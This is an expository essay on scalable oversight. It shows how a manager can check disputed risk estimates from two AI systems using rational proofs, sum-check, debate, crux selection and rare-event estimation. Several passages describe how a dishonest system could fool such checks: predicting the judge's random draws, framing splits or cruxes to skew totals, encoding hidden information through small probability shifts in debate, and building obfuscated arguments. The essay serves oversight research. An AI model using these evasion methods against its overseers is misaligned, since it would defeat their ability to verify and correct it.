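Instead of waiting to see whether real pumps fail, the manager could ask about a simulator. Suppose A and B accept the same simulator, whose input is a list of 40 yes-or-no settings, such as whether the water is gritty in March. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, and on each one the simulated pump either fails or survives the year. A says it fails on 2% of them, about 22 billion, and B says 8%, about 88 billion. This dispute has an exact answer, but the manager can't run the simulator on every input to find it.

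### Running the simulator directly

The manager can draw inputs at random, run the simulator on each, and count the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share of failures in *n* runs differs from the true share by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). A and B are 6 percentage points apart, so the manager needs an estimate within 3 points, and about 2,050 runs give one with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so a simulator with a thousand times as many possible inputs would need no more runs.

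The bound is conservative because it allows for a true share near 50%, where results vary most. If the share is near 5%, roughly 200 runs give the same precision. If one of the systems is right, a likelihood ratio test needs fewer than a hundred runs on average to reach 20 to 1. However, the direct estimate would also show if both systems were wrong.

Rare events are much harder to check by sampling. Suppose A and B disagree about the chance that the casing will burst and flood a town, which would cost $2 billion. A $5,000 safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 2.5 in a million. A says it is 1 in a million, and B says it is 4 in a million. Reaching 20-to-1 odds in favor of the correct estimate takes an average of about 1.2 million runs if B is right and 1.9 million if A is right. If each run takes an hour, even 1.2 million runs would take more than 130 years of computing.

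### Paying for an exact count

A system that has already computed the share can simply report it, and a proper score makes honesty its best choice even if the manager does only one run. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, built a new type of proof on this idea. The prover, meaning the system that makes the claim, lies only when lying pays. In their main example, the prover counts how many assignments of true and false to a formula's variables make the formula true. For the pump, failing inputs take the place of those assignments:

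1. The system states a count, which the manager divides by 2⁴⁰ to get a share *p*.
2. The manager draws one input at random and runs the simulator on it.
3. The manager pays 2 − 2(1 − *p*)² dollars if the pump fails and 2 − 2*p*² if it survives.

The payment is $2 minus twice the Brier loss, so a system that misstates the share by *δ* loses an average of 2*δ*² dollars. If B is right, A is off by 6 percentage points and loses an average of 0.72 cents.

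The manager never checks the count, and one run gives almost no information about a trillion inputs. The only reason to believe the count is that a system that knows the right one would lose money, on average, by reporting another. That loss can be tiny. Reporting 1 in a million when the share is 4 in a million costs less than two billionths of a cent, so any system that has to pay for its own computing would rather guess than count. To make the same error cost $1, the manager would have to raise the largest possible payment from $2 to about $111 billion.

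Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, looked for proofs that also work on provers who ignore small losses. If the largest payment is $1, a proof has a utility gap of *u* when any prover that misleads the judge about a yes-or-no question loses at least 1/*u* dollars, so a smaller *u* is a stronger guarantee. They found proofs in which *u* stays constant as the problem grows, but these cover fewer questions. In one version, the judge uses very little memory and randomness and hears a single message. This version covers questions that a computer could answer quickly by sending a fixed number of queries, all at once, to a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. These questions include many optimisation problems, but nobody knows how to count failing inputs exactly in this way.

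Questioning several provers separately helps. In earlier work, Chen and colleagues showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, proofs that pay multiple provers can keep a constant gap and still cover more problems than the corresponding proofs without payments.

### Proofs that hold whatever the prover wants

An interactive proof does not depend on any assumption about the prover's motives. The judge questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability, and a false claim has only a low probability of being accepted, whatever strategy the prover uses.

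Sum-check, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, is an interactive proof for the sum of a formula's values over all its inputs. Suppose the pump has only two settings, a worn seal (*x*) and gritty water (*y*), and fails if either is 1. The formula *F*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 for the three inputs where the pump fails and 0 for the other, so the true total is 3, but A claims it is 2. Both sides keep only the remainder of each number after division by the prime 101.

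1. A sends a formula for how the total over *y* depends on *x*. The true one is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. A's values must add up to 2, so it sends 2*x*.
2. The manager picks a random *x* from 0 to 100, say 5. A's formula gives 10, while the true one gives 6. A must now defend the false claim that *F*(5, 0) + *F*(5, 1) = 10.
3. A sends a formula for how *F*(5, *y*) depends on *y*. The true one is 5 − 4*y*. A's values must add up to 10, so it sends the constant 5.
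4. The manager picks a random *y*, say 7, and works out that *F*(5, 7) = −23, which leaves 78. A's formula gives 5, so the manager rejects the claim.

A avoids detection only if the manager picks a number at which A's false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so A's chance over both rounds is at most 2 in 101. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives a general bound of *Nd*/*q* for *N* settings, a formula of degree *d* in each, and a prime *q*. With 40 settings, degree 10 and a prime near a billion billion, the chance is negligible. The manager evaluates the formula once instead of a trillion times. The manager must also reject any message whose degree is too high, a check that *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) identifies as essential to the proof. Otherwise A could send a curve that matches the true one almost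 everywhere but has false values at 0 and 1.

The manager needs the simulator's formula for this, because nobody can run a physical simulation with the water's grittiness set to 7. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended sum-check to long computations made of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The judge's work then depends mainly on the size of the input and the number of layers, and very little on the total number of operations.

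Real simulators also round their numbers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that the layered method can work when both sides round. The judge always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small margin of the exact answer, and very probably rejects any output outside a larger margin. Rounding lets a dishonest prover introduce a small error at every layer, so the precision the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

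A judge who can run the simulator but has no formula can use Goldwasser and Sipser's 1986 protocol for proving that a set is large. In the flood dispute, B says that about 4.4 million of the inputs burst the casing, while A says about 1.1 million.

1. The manager picks a random hash function, a rule that scatters the 1.1 trillion inputs over 32,768 bins, and names one bin.
2. That bin should hold about 134 bursting inputs if B is right and about 34 if A is. The manager asks B for 75 of them.
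3. The manager checks that all 75 are different and belong in the bin, then runs the simulator on each.

A hashing lemma in Holenstein and Künzler (2018), *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, implies that B can meet the demand with a probability of at least 96% if B is right and less than 2% if A is right. The manager does 75 runs instead of more than a million.

A system can withhold bursting inputs but can't invent them, so the protocol proves only that a set is at least a certain size. The manager should therefore put the demand to whichever system reports the higher risk, here B. A could try to prove that the set of safe inputs is large, but the two systems' figures for that set, 999,999 and 999,996 in a million, are too close for this method to distinguish efficiently. Fortnow found a way to prove that a set is small in 1987, but it requires the judge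 to have a random member of the set that the prover doesn't know. To find one bursting input, the manager would need about 250,000 runs if B is right and a million if A is.

### Proofs about a set of records

Sometimes the judge has records but no simulator. Suppose A bases its 2% on a huge archive of pump logs and says the logs evenly cover a million combinations of operating conditions. The manager can draw logs at random, but a few hundred draws would contain almost no repeats, even if many of the million combinations were missing.

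Chiesa and Gur began the study of interactive proofs for this situation in 2018. Herman and Rothblum then showed that a prover can greatly reduce the number of samples a judge needs for any property that doesn't depend on the labels, such as how evenly the logs are spread. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of samples needed with and without a prover. For *k* combinations, telling a nearly even spread from a very uneven one takes at least on the order of *k*/log *k* samples without a prover. A prover who wants to show that the spread is even can reduce this to about √*k*. Ignoring constants, a million combinations would take about 70,000 samples without the prover and about 1,000 with it.

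No prover can reduce the number of samples much further. When the claim is that a distribution is perfectly even, the judge already knows what an honest prover would answer and could supply those answers itself. A proof that needed fewer samples would therefore let the judge test for evenness without a prover, using equally few samples, but that test is known to need about √*k* samples.

Canonne and colleagues found that proving instead that the spread is uneven takes only a constant number of samples. B can do this through a guessing game. The manager tosses a coin and shows B either the conditions from a random log or a combination picked evenly from the full list, and B says which it was. If unevenness is measured from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (as uneven as possible), B can be right 95% of the time when the archive is at 0.9, but at most 55% of the time when it is at 0.1. A few dozen rounds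 are enough to tell these cases apart. The game can't prove evenness, because a prover can always pretend not to see a difference. A therefore needs far more of the manager's time to defend an even archive than B needs to expose a badly skewed one.

### Computations that include human judgement

Some procedures depend on people's answers to questions. Suppose A follows a 10,000-step procedure to decide whether the waterworks can do without a standby, and some steps require an engineer to judge whether a vibration trace shows wear. Different engineers give different answers, so the procedure's result is partly random. A claims the procedure returns "no standby needed" with a probability of at least two thirds, and B disputes this.

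*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate designed for such procedures. "Doubly efficient" means an honest debater can win with about as much work as the procedure takes, while the judge does far less.

1. At each step, A states the probability that the answer is yes, given the answers so far.
2. Separate copies of A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and subtract 1 if the total exceeds 1. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than A's probability.
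3. B can stop the debate at any step by saying that A's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people. B wins if the share who say yes differs from A's number by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise A wins.
4. If B never objects, the last answer is the result.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a system reviews studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves one study out because the system gives a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other system objects, human raters read the study, and the first system wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

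The method works only if small errors have small effects. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most *ε* changes the probability of the final result by less than *Kε*. A procedure that asks 1,000 questions and returns one of the answers at random has a *K* of about 1. One that raises an alarm if any of 1,000 checks finds a fault can have a *K* near 1,000. Raising each check's chance of finding a fault from 0 to 0.1% raises the chance of an alarm from 0 to 63%. Each error is too small for B to prove to the judge, but together they change the result.

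The number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the constants are enormous. When *K* is 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Even then, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, so the judge would have to repeat the debate to be confident. The waterworks couldn't practically run the protocol as written.

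Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the tolerance also lets a debater such as A shift every probability slightly without hurting its chance of winning. The verdict may still be right, but the shifts can carry information about some other question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that persist in one direction over many rounds, which gives the judge more work.

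Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover is enough if the procedure's result stays the same when a small share *ε* of the human answers are wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the judge then needs to check about 1/*ε* answers, or 20 if *ε* is 5%. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such method covers every procedure. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

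The judge doesn't need a prover for the simplest procedures. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a proof system on majority votes and notes that the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many votes directly. A prover is useful when the procedure processes the answers further, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

### Who controls the draws and the simulator

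All these methods fail if a system can predict or choose the judge's random numbers. In Azar and Micali's scheme, a system that knew which input the manager would run could report 100% or 0% to match the result and collect the full $2. In sum-check, A could send a false line that crosses the true one at the number the manager was about to pick. B could win the flood dispute by choosing a hash function that puts its bursting inputs in the same bin. The manager should therefore draw each random number only after receiving the claim it will test, and from a source neither system controls.

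In the debate, the sum of the two random numbers is unpredictable if either number is. But copies of A and B that cooperate could choose both numbers. The judge can prevent this by supplying the numbers, and the machine-checked version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof uses outside randomness.

The manager also needs a copy of the simulator that neither system can alter, fixed before the reports come in. Holenstein and Künzler studied the case where only the prover has access to the distribution, so the judge must rely on the prover for both the outcomes and their probabilities. A dishonest prover can then use a different distribution. Holenstein and Künzler show that no protocol can even force the stated probabilities to match how often the judge gets each outcome. Their protocol guarantees only that, on average, the stated probability is not too low.

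Even a perfect proof applies only to the simulator. If the simulator ignores corrosion, the simulated pump can fail on exactly 2% of inputs while the real pump at the waterworks has an 8% chance of failing.

### Events too rare to sample

If neither system can produce bursting inputs, or both withhold them, the manager has to estimate the probability another way. One method is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The manager runs 1,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest peak pressure. They then make varied copies of those, keep the top tenth again, and continue until the casings burst. If that takes six stages, the estimate is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million. In ideal conditions, the typical error is about 23%, which is small enough to tell 1 in a million from 4 in a million. But the method can miss bursts that happen without a gradual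 rise in pressure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular word, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They worked with the model's internal activations, because methods that searched for suitable input texts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another activation-based method tended to overestimate. When the score penalized errors in both directions about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The other method could do better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. A manager worried about flooding a town might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

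The comparison uses a proper score designed for tiny probabilities, because the Brier score hardly separates the reports in that range and the log score can be infinite. This score depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, stays finite at zero, and lets the judge choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Calculating it requires knowing the true probabilities, so a judge can use it to choose between methods on test cases, but not to settle the dispute itself.

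Another approach is to reason about how the parts interact. If a stuck valve and a dead pressure sensor each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and nothing is known to connect them, a sensible first estimate of the chance of both is 1 in a million. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Anyone can overturn the estimate by finding a connection. If B points out that one power surge would cause both faults, the estimate could rise to as much as 1 in 1,000.

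Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that takes any set of such arguments and returns a best estimate. This would suit a weak judge because A and B could each submit arguments for the program to combine. They listed properties a good estimator should have but knew of no estimator with all of them. They also expected valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse, so a system could mislead the judge by choosing which valid arguments to submit.

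In one narrow setting, reasoning of this kind already beats sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple neural networks with random weights. Its method tracks the approximate distribution of values through each layer, without running the network on any inputs. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always have included no cases. But the method is only known to work well on random networks, and training gives a network structure that the method doesn't account for, so it can't yet settle a dispute about a trained model or a pump simulator.

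### What depends on unproved assumptions

Theorems establish the sample sizes above, the error bounds for sum-check and the set-size protocol, and the resources the debate requires. None of these results depends on an unproven assumption about how hard problems are to compute. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that counting failing inputs is hard in general. If someone found a fast way to do it, these protocols would still be correct, but the manager could count the inputs without them.

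Some comparisons between methods depend on open questions. Azar and Micali's claim that a one-message rational proof can do more than a one-message proof without payments assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly broad classes of problems built on NP, and it collapses if the classes stop growing at some level. No one has proved or disproved this assumption or the weaker one that no fast method solves every NP problem, known as P ≠ NP.

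Some versions of these proofs also rely on cryptography, either to reduce the work involved or to keep data private. To hide the prover's private data from the judge, Das and colleagues need functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Two of the four protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* are secure only against provers with limited computing power. A judge facing a system that might break the cryptography should use the versions that are secure against any prover, even though they take more rounds and more checking.

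## Splitting the probability into conditional claims

A real pump comes without a simulator that both systems accept, but the manager can still narrow the dispute by asking what each number depends on. Suppose both systems name the seal as the likeliest cause of failure, because it may degrade in the heat of the pump house. By the law of total probability, the chance of failure is

P(seal degrades) × P(failure if it degrades) + P(seal holds) × P(failure if it holds)

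The manager asks each system for the separate numbers.

| System | Seal degrades | Failure if it degrades | Failure if it holds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11% | 1% | 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% |
| B | 70% | 11% | 1% | 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 1% = 8% |

The systems disagree only about the seal, and an engineer can settle that by running one at the pump house's temperature on a test bench. If the seal degrades, both systems should estimate 11% and the manager buys the standby, but if it holds, both should estimate 1% and the manager doesn't buy it. The manager can make this choice without deciding whether 2% or 8% was right.

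The bench test is also better evidence about the two systems than the pump's own performance would be. A degraded seal is seven times as probable under B's number as under A's, and a sound seal is three times as probable under A's as under B's. A year without a pump failure is only 1.07 times as probable under A's number as under B's.

Real systems will rarely agree this closely on the other numbers. When they don't, the manager can put one system's answer into the other's calculation. Suppose A had said 8% if the seal degrades and about 1.3% if it holds, which also gives 2% overall. Replacing A's 10% chance of degradation with B's 70% raises A's total to 6%, and replacing B's 70% with A's 10% lowers B's total to 2%. The disagreement about the seal therefore accounts for four to six of the six percentage points between them, depending on whose calculation the manager starts with.

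### Ranking the candidates

A smaller question whose answer would change the probability of the main one is called a crux. Most disputes have many possible cruxes, and the manager can't afford to test them all. A common way to rank them is by value of information, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability *p*, in bits:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

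It is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. If the crux comes out yes with probability *q*, and the main probability then becomes *p*₁, or *p*₀ after a no, the value of information is

*H*(*p*) − *q* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)

For the seal, this gives

- A: 0.1414 − 0.1 × 0.4999 − 0.9 × 0.0808 = 0.019 bits
- B: 0.4022 − 0.7 × 0.4999 − 0.3 × 0.0808 = 0.028 bits.

Learning whether the pump will fail would remove all the entropy. Learning the answer to the seal question would remove, on average, 13% of it under A's probabilities and 7% under B's.

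Two other candidates are whether the power supply will be unsteady this year and whether the casing has a hidden flaw. Both systems give a 50% chance that the supply will be unsteady. A puts the chance of failure at 3.5% with an unsteady supply and 0.5% with a steady one, while B puts it at 14% and 2%. Both also give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw, which would raise the chance of failure to 60%. The last two columns of the table show how much the manager would save on average, according to each system's numbers, by learning each answer before deciding about the standby.

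| Candidate crux | Value for A (bits) | Value for B (bits) | Expected gap afterwards | Saving, by A's numbers | Saving, by B's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the seal degrade in heat? | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0 points | $600 | $1,200 |
| Is the power supply unsteady? | 0.009 | 0.039 | 6 points | $0 | $1,500 |
| Does the casing have a hidden flaw? | 0.002 | 0.001 | 6 points | $55 | $0 |

The flaw would matter a great deal if it existed, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is nearly worthless. The power supply has a slightly higher average value of information than the seal, but asking about it wouldn't narrow the gap between the systems on average. The answer would leave them either 10.5 or 1.5 points apart, which averages to the 6 points they started with. In general, a crux can't be expected to narrow the gap if both systems give it the same probability. A manager who wants to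 resolve the dispute needs questions that are informative and to which the systems give different probabilities. The seal meets both conditions, and a bench test costing less than $600 is worth running whichever system is right.

### Looking for cruxes in a real dispute

One question rarely explains a whole dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for cruxes between people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about the risk. The two groups worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023, with moderated calls in which each side had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the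 median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The participants gave quick forecasts on 33 questions and longer ones on four. By the end, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Even that movement was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk.

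The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. Both thought a no more likely, which would narrow the gap to about 19 points.

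The law of total probability explains part of this. Since forecasters should expect their probability to stay the same on average, someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The sceptics couldn't expect any question resolving by 2030 to move them far. The two sides also needed different information. Each side's five most informative cruxes had nothing in common with the other's, apart from questions about whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned side's top crux was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't have moved at all in response, and the expected effect of the answer was to widen the disagreement.

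More time and better incentives to persuade might not have helped. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament didn't move either side much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both groups in the later project could summarise each other's arguments well. Another possible explanation, from *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so one side's split may not suit the other.

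Scholars who run joint studies with their critics report more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually test the disputed point with an experiment, as the manager can with the seal, but nobody could do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

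A better search can find more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about which events would change their view of AI risk, then wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters rated a subset of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Even the best question overall had only 6.3% of the maximum value, and conducting that many interviews is far too much work for a $5,000 standby.

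### Asking AI systems for the cruxes

The manager would therefore prefer to get the cruxes from A and B. In *CruxBench*, published in September 2026, Dai, Piao and colleagues tested how well language models propose cruxes. They took 293 settled questions from Polymarket and gave eight models up to ten news articles on each. For each question, a model had to propose one yes-or-no question that would resolve within a given 30-day window and whose answer would be informative about the main question. Another model then determined the answer to the proposed question and the date it became known.

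The score was how far the market price moved at that point, comparing the average price over the previous 24 hours, *p*, with the average over the next 24, *p*′:

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

The average of this score over the possible answers equals the value of information. In the seal example, A's probability moves from 2% to 11% if the seal degrades, for a score of 0.147 bits, and from 2% to 1% if it holds, for a score of 0.0045 bits. Weighting these scores by A's 10% and 90% gives 0.019 bits, as before. But only one answer ever occurs, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a crux was well chosen. Dai and colleagues therefore compare only the models' average scores.

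| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| The other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight figure isn't a fair target, because some large price movements are noise or surprises nobody could have anticipated. Newer models have replaced all eight, and scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so current systems probably do better. The cruxes also had some practical use. Giving three other models the answers to Claude's questions improved their average Brier score on the main questions from 0.198 to 0.176.

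Small differences in wording had large effects. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the DeepSeek model's was whether they would arrest and charge one. Two arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and moved it by 0.002 bits.

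A system may also be wrong about what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues ran a forecasting system many times on the same question, looked for factual points on which the runs disagreed, and compared these with the cruxes a model had named in advance. They tested 59 college basketball games, with nine runs each, and 15 Metaculus events, with about 30 runs each.

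To allow for differences in wording, they grouped cruxes that meant roughly the same thing and counted the groups that contained both cruxes named in advance and cruxes found by comparison. As a baseline, they shuffled these two labels among the same cruxes and counted again.

| Questions | Groups containing both kinds | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
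| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The advance list was largely about different things from the points on which the runs differed. If it had been a random sample of those points, the two columns would have matched. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while the runs disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the shortfall by about a third, so vagueness explained only part of it.

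Extracting cruxes from the reasoning in a single run worked better. It came within 6.4 points of its baseline on the basketball games and matched its baseline on the Metaculus events. But one run still missed most of the cruxes for the games, and even five of the nine runs together found only 61% of them.

The models in the main tests were small, and for the Metaculus events, the model that named cruxes in advance hadn't seen the search results used in the runs. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the missed ones may have mattered less. Still, the manager shouldn't rely on B's own explanation of its 8% estimate. It is safer to run A and B several times each in separate sessions, list the facts on which the runs differ, and ask both systems for the probabilities needed to rank those facts.

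### How a split can mislead

The law of total probability holds for every way of dividing up a question, so a coherent forecaster would reach the same total whichever split the manager used. Real forecasters' totals depend on the split, so a system arguing for a particular answer can choose a split that produces it. In the dispute about AI risk, sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while the concerned side argued, among other things, that survival would require many things to go right.

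Both systems can do the same with the pump. A might say that the pump fails only if the water is gritty (40%), the grit then wears through the seal (50%), the leak reaches the motor (50%), and the alarm misses the leak (20%). Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of failure. B might say that the pump survives only if the seal, bearings, motor and controller all last the year. If each has a 98% chance of lasting, the pump has a 92% chance of surviving and an 8% chance of failing.

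Each calculation leaves something out, though neither looks unreasonable. A has described only one way for the pump to fail, so the manager should ask for the probability of all the others. B has multiplied as if the four parts failed independently. If one hot week would destroy all four together, and nothing else would destroy any of them, the chance of failure is only 2%.

Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. The alarm may miss 20% of leaks in general but 60% of those caused by grit, because grit also clogs its sensor. Using 60% instead of 20% raises A's total from 2% to 6%, past the manager's threshold. Small distortions also compound in long chains. In a chain of ten steps, lowering each probability from 80% to 70% cuts the product from 10.7% to 2.8%, though no single answer looks outrageous. Debate, the subject of the next section, also has to deal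 with errors hidden among many subclaims.

A system can also word the crux in its own favor. Suppose B defines degradation as any measurable hardening of the seal, which it thinks is 95% likely. The test will then almost certainly come out yes, and a careless manager might move to 11%. But if hardening is 95% likely and failure is only 8% likely overall, failure after hardening can be at most 8.4% likely, so B can't coherently put it at 11%. The manager should therefore ask for all the numbers again whenever the wording changes, and check them for contradictions. People make this mistake too. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped six of 647 sets of forecasts because the numbers were still impossible after the participants had a chance to revise them.

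Some conditional claims are never scored because their condition doesn't occur. Suppose B overstates the risk of failure in a heatwave by 30 percentage points. Under the earlier charge of $10,000 times the Brier loss, this costs B an expected $900 if there is a heatwave. If B thinks a heatwave has a 1% chance, the expected cost is only $9. But if the manager puts the chance of a heatwave at 20%, B's overstatement raises the manager's estimate of the overall risk by 6 points, which is the entire difference between A's and B's numbers. The manager can limit this by also asking B for the probability of a heatwave and an overall probability of failure, and scoring both whether or not a heatwave occurs.

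In the dispute about AI risk, the condition corresponding to the heatwave was that AI would cause two disasters by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it a 0.25% chance. Such answers help to explain what a forecaster believes, but there is little prospect of checking them.

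Finally, a conditional probability describes what an event would indicate, which may differ from what it would cause. New AI regulations might reduce risk, but a forecaster could reasonably become more worried on hearing that they had passed, because governments might have acted only after something alarming happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants based their answers on what an event would indicate. Ten participants said very rapid economic growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Some took growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

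The same confusion could cost the waterworks money. The manager can use the 11% and 1% to predict failure once the bench test is over, but can't conclude from them that a heat-resistant seal would lower the risk from 11% to 1%. If the heat that ruins the seal also ruins the bearings, a better seal might lower the risk only to 9%, and the manager would still need the standby. Asking the systems to forecast failure with the new seal fitted addresses the right question, but that forecast is conditional on the manager's own action, so a system could use it to influence the manager's choice. The engineer can avoid this problem by running several pumps in the heat, with the better seal fitted to a random half of them, and counting how many of each kind fail.

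## Having the systems argue over subclaims

An engineer can test a seal on a bench, but many disputes depend on a long chain of reasoning that no single test can settle. In those disputes, the systems can argue until they reach a piece small enough for the manager to check. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In its recursive form, one system splits its claim into subclaims, its opponent picks one to challenge, and the first system splits that one further. When the disputed piece is small enough to check, the judge rules on it, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

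Suppose A claims that heat won't damage the new seal. A supports this with two subclaims, that the material is sound up to 90°C and that the water in the pump never exceeds 70°C. B challenges the second. A splits it into twelve statements, one for each month, and B picks August. The manager opens the temperature log for August, finds a reading of 94°C, and rules for B.

If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument has three levels, a thousand small statements support the main claim, and the manager checks only one. Christiano's wagers on parts of an argument also save reading, but the size of the bets determines what the judge reads, whereas in this method the opponent chooses. The method relies on the fact that a false claim must have at least one false subclaim, so an opponent who can always find one will defeat every false claim.

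### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Suppose A's argument is a computation made of simple steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. A writes down the result of every step, and B names a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step B named, one bit for A's result in that step, and two for the inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps.

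Different rules could not much reduce the number of bits the judge has to read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each place based on the earlier answers, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places. So if the verdict depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Choosing places at random could lower that minimum by at most three bits.

The number of bits stays roughly proportional to the logarithm of the input's length for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But these proofs assume both debaters have unlimited computing power, so B can always find the wrong step. If a real opponent points to a correct step instead, the judge checks that step and rules for the wrong side.

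### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

In their example, A multiplies two primes of about 309 digits each and claims that the 617-digit product is prime. B can tell that this is false because the Miller–Rabin test quickly detects that a number has factors without finding them. A then splits its claim into ten subclaims. The first is that no factor lies in the first tenth of the possible range, the second that none lies in the second tenth, and so on. Both systems can tell that one of the ten is false, but neither can tell which.

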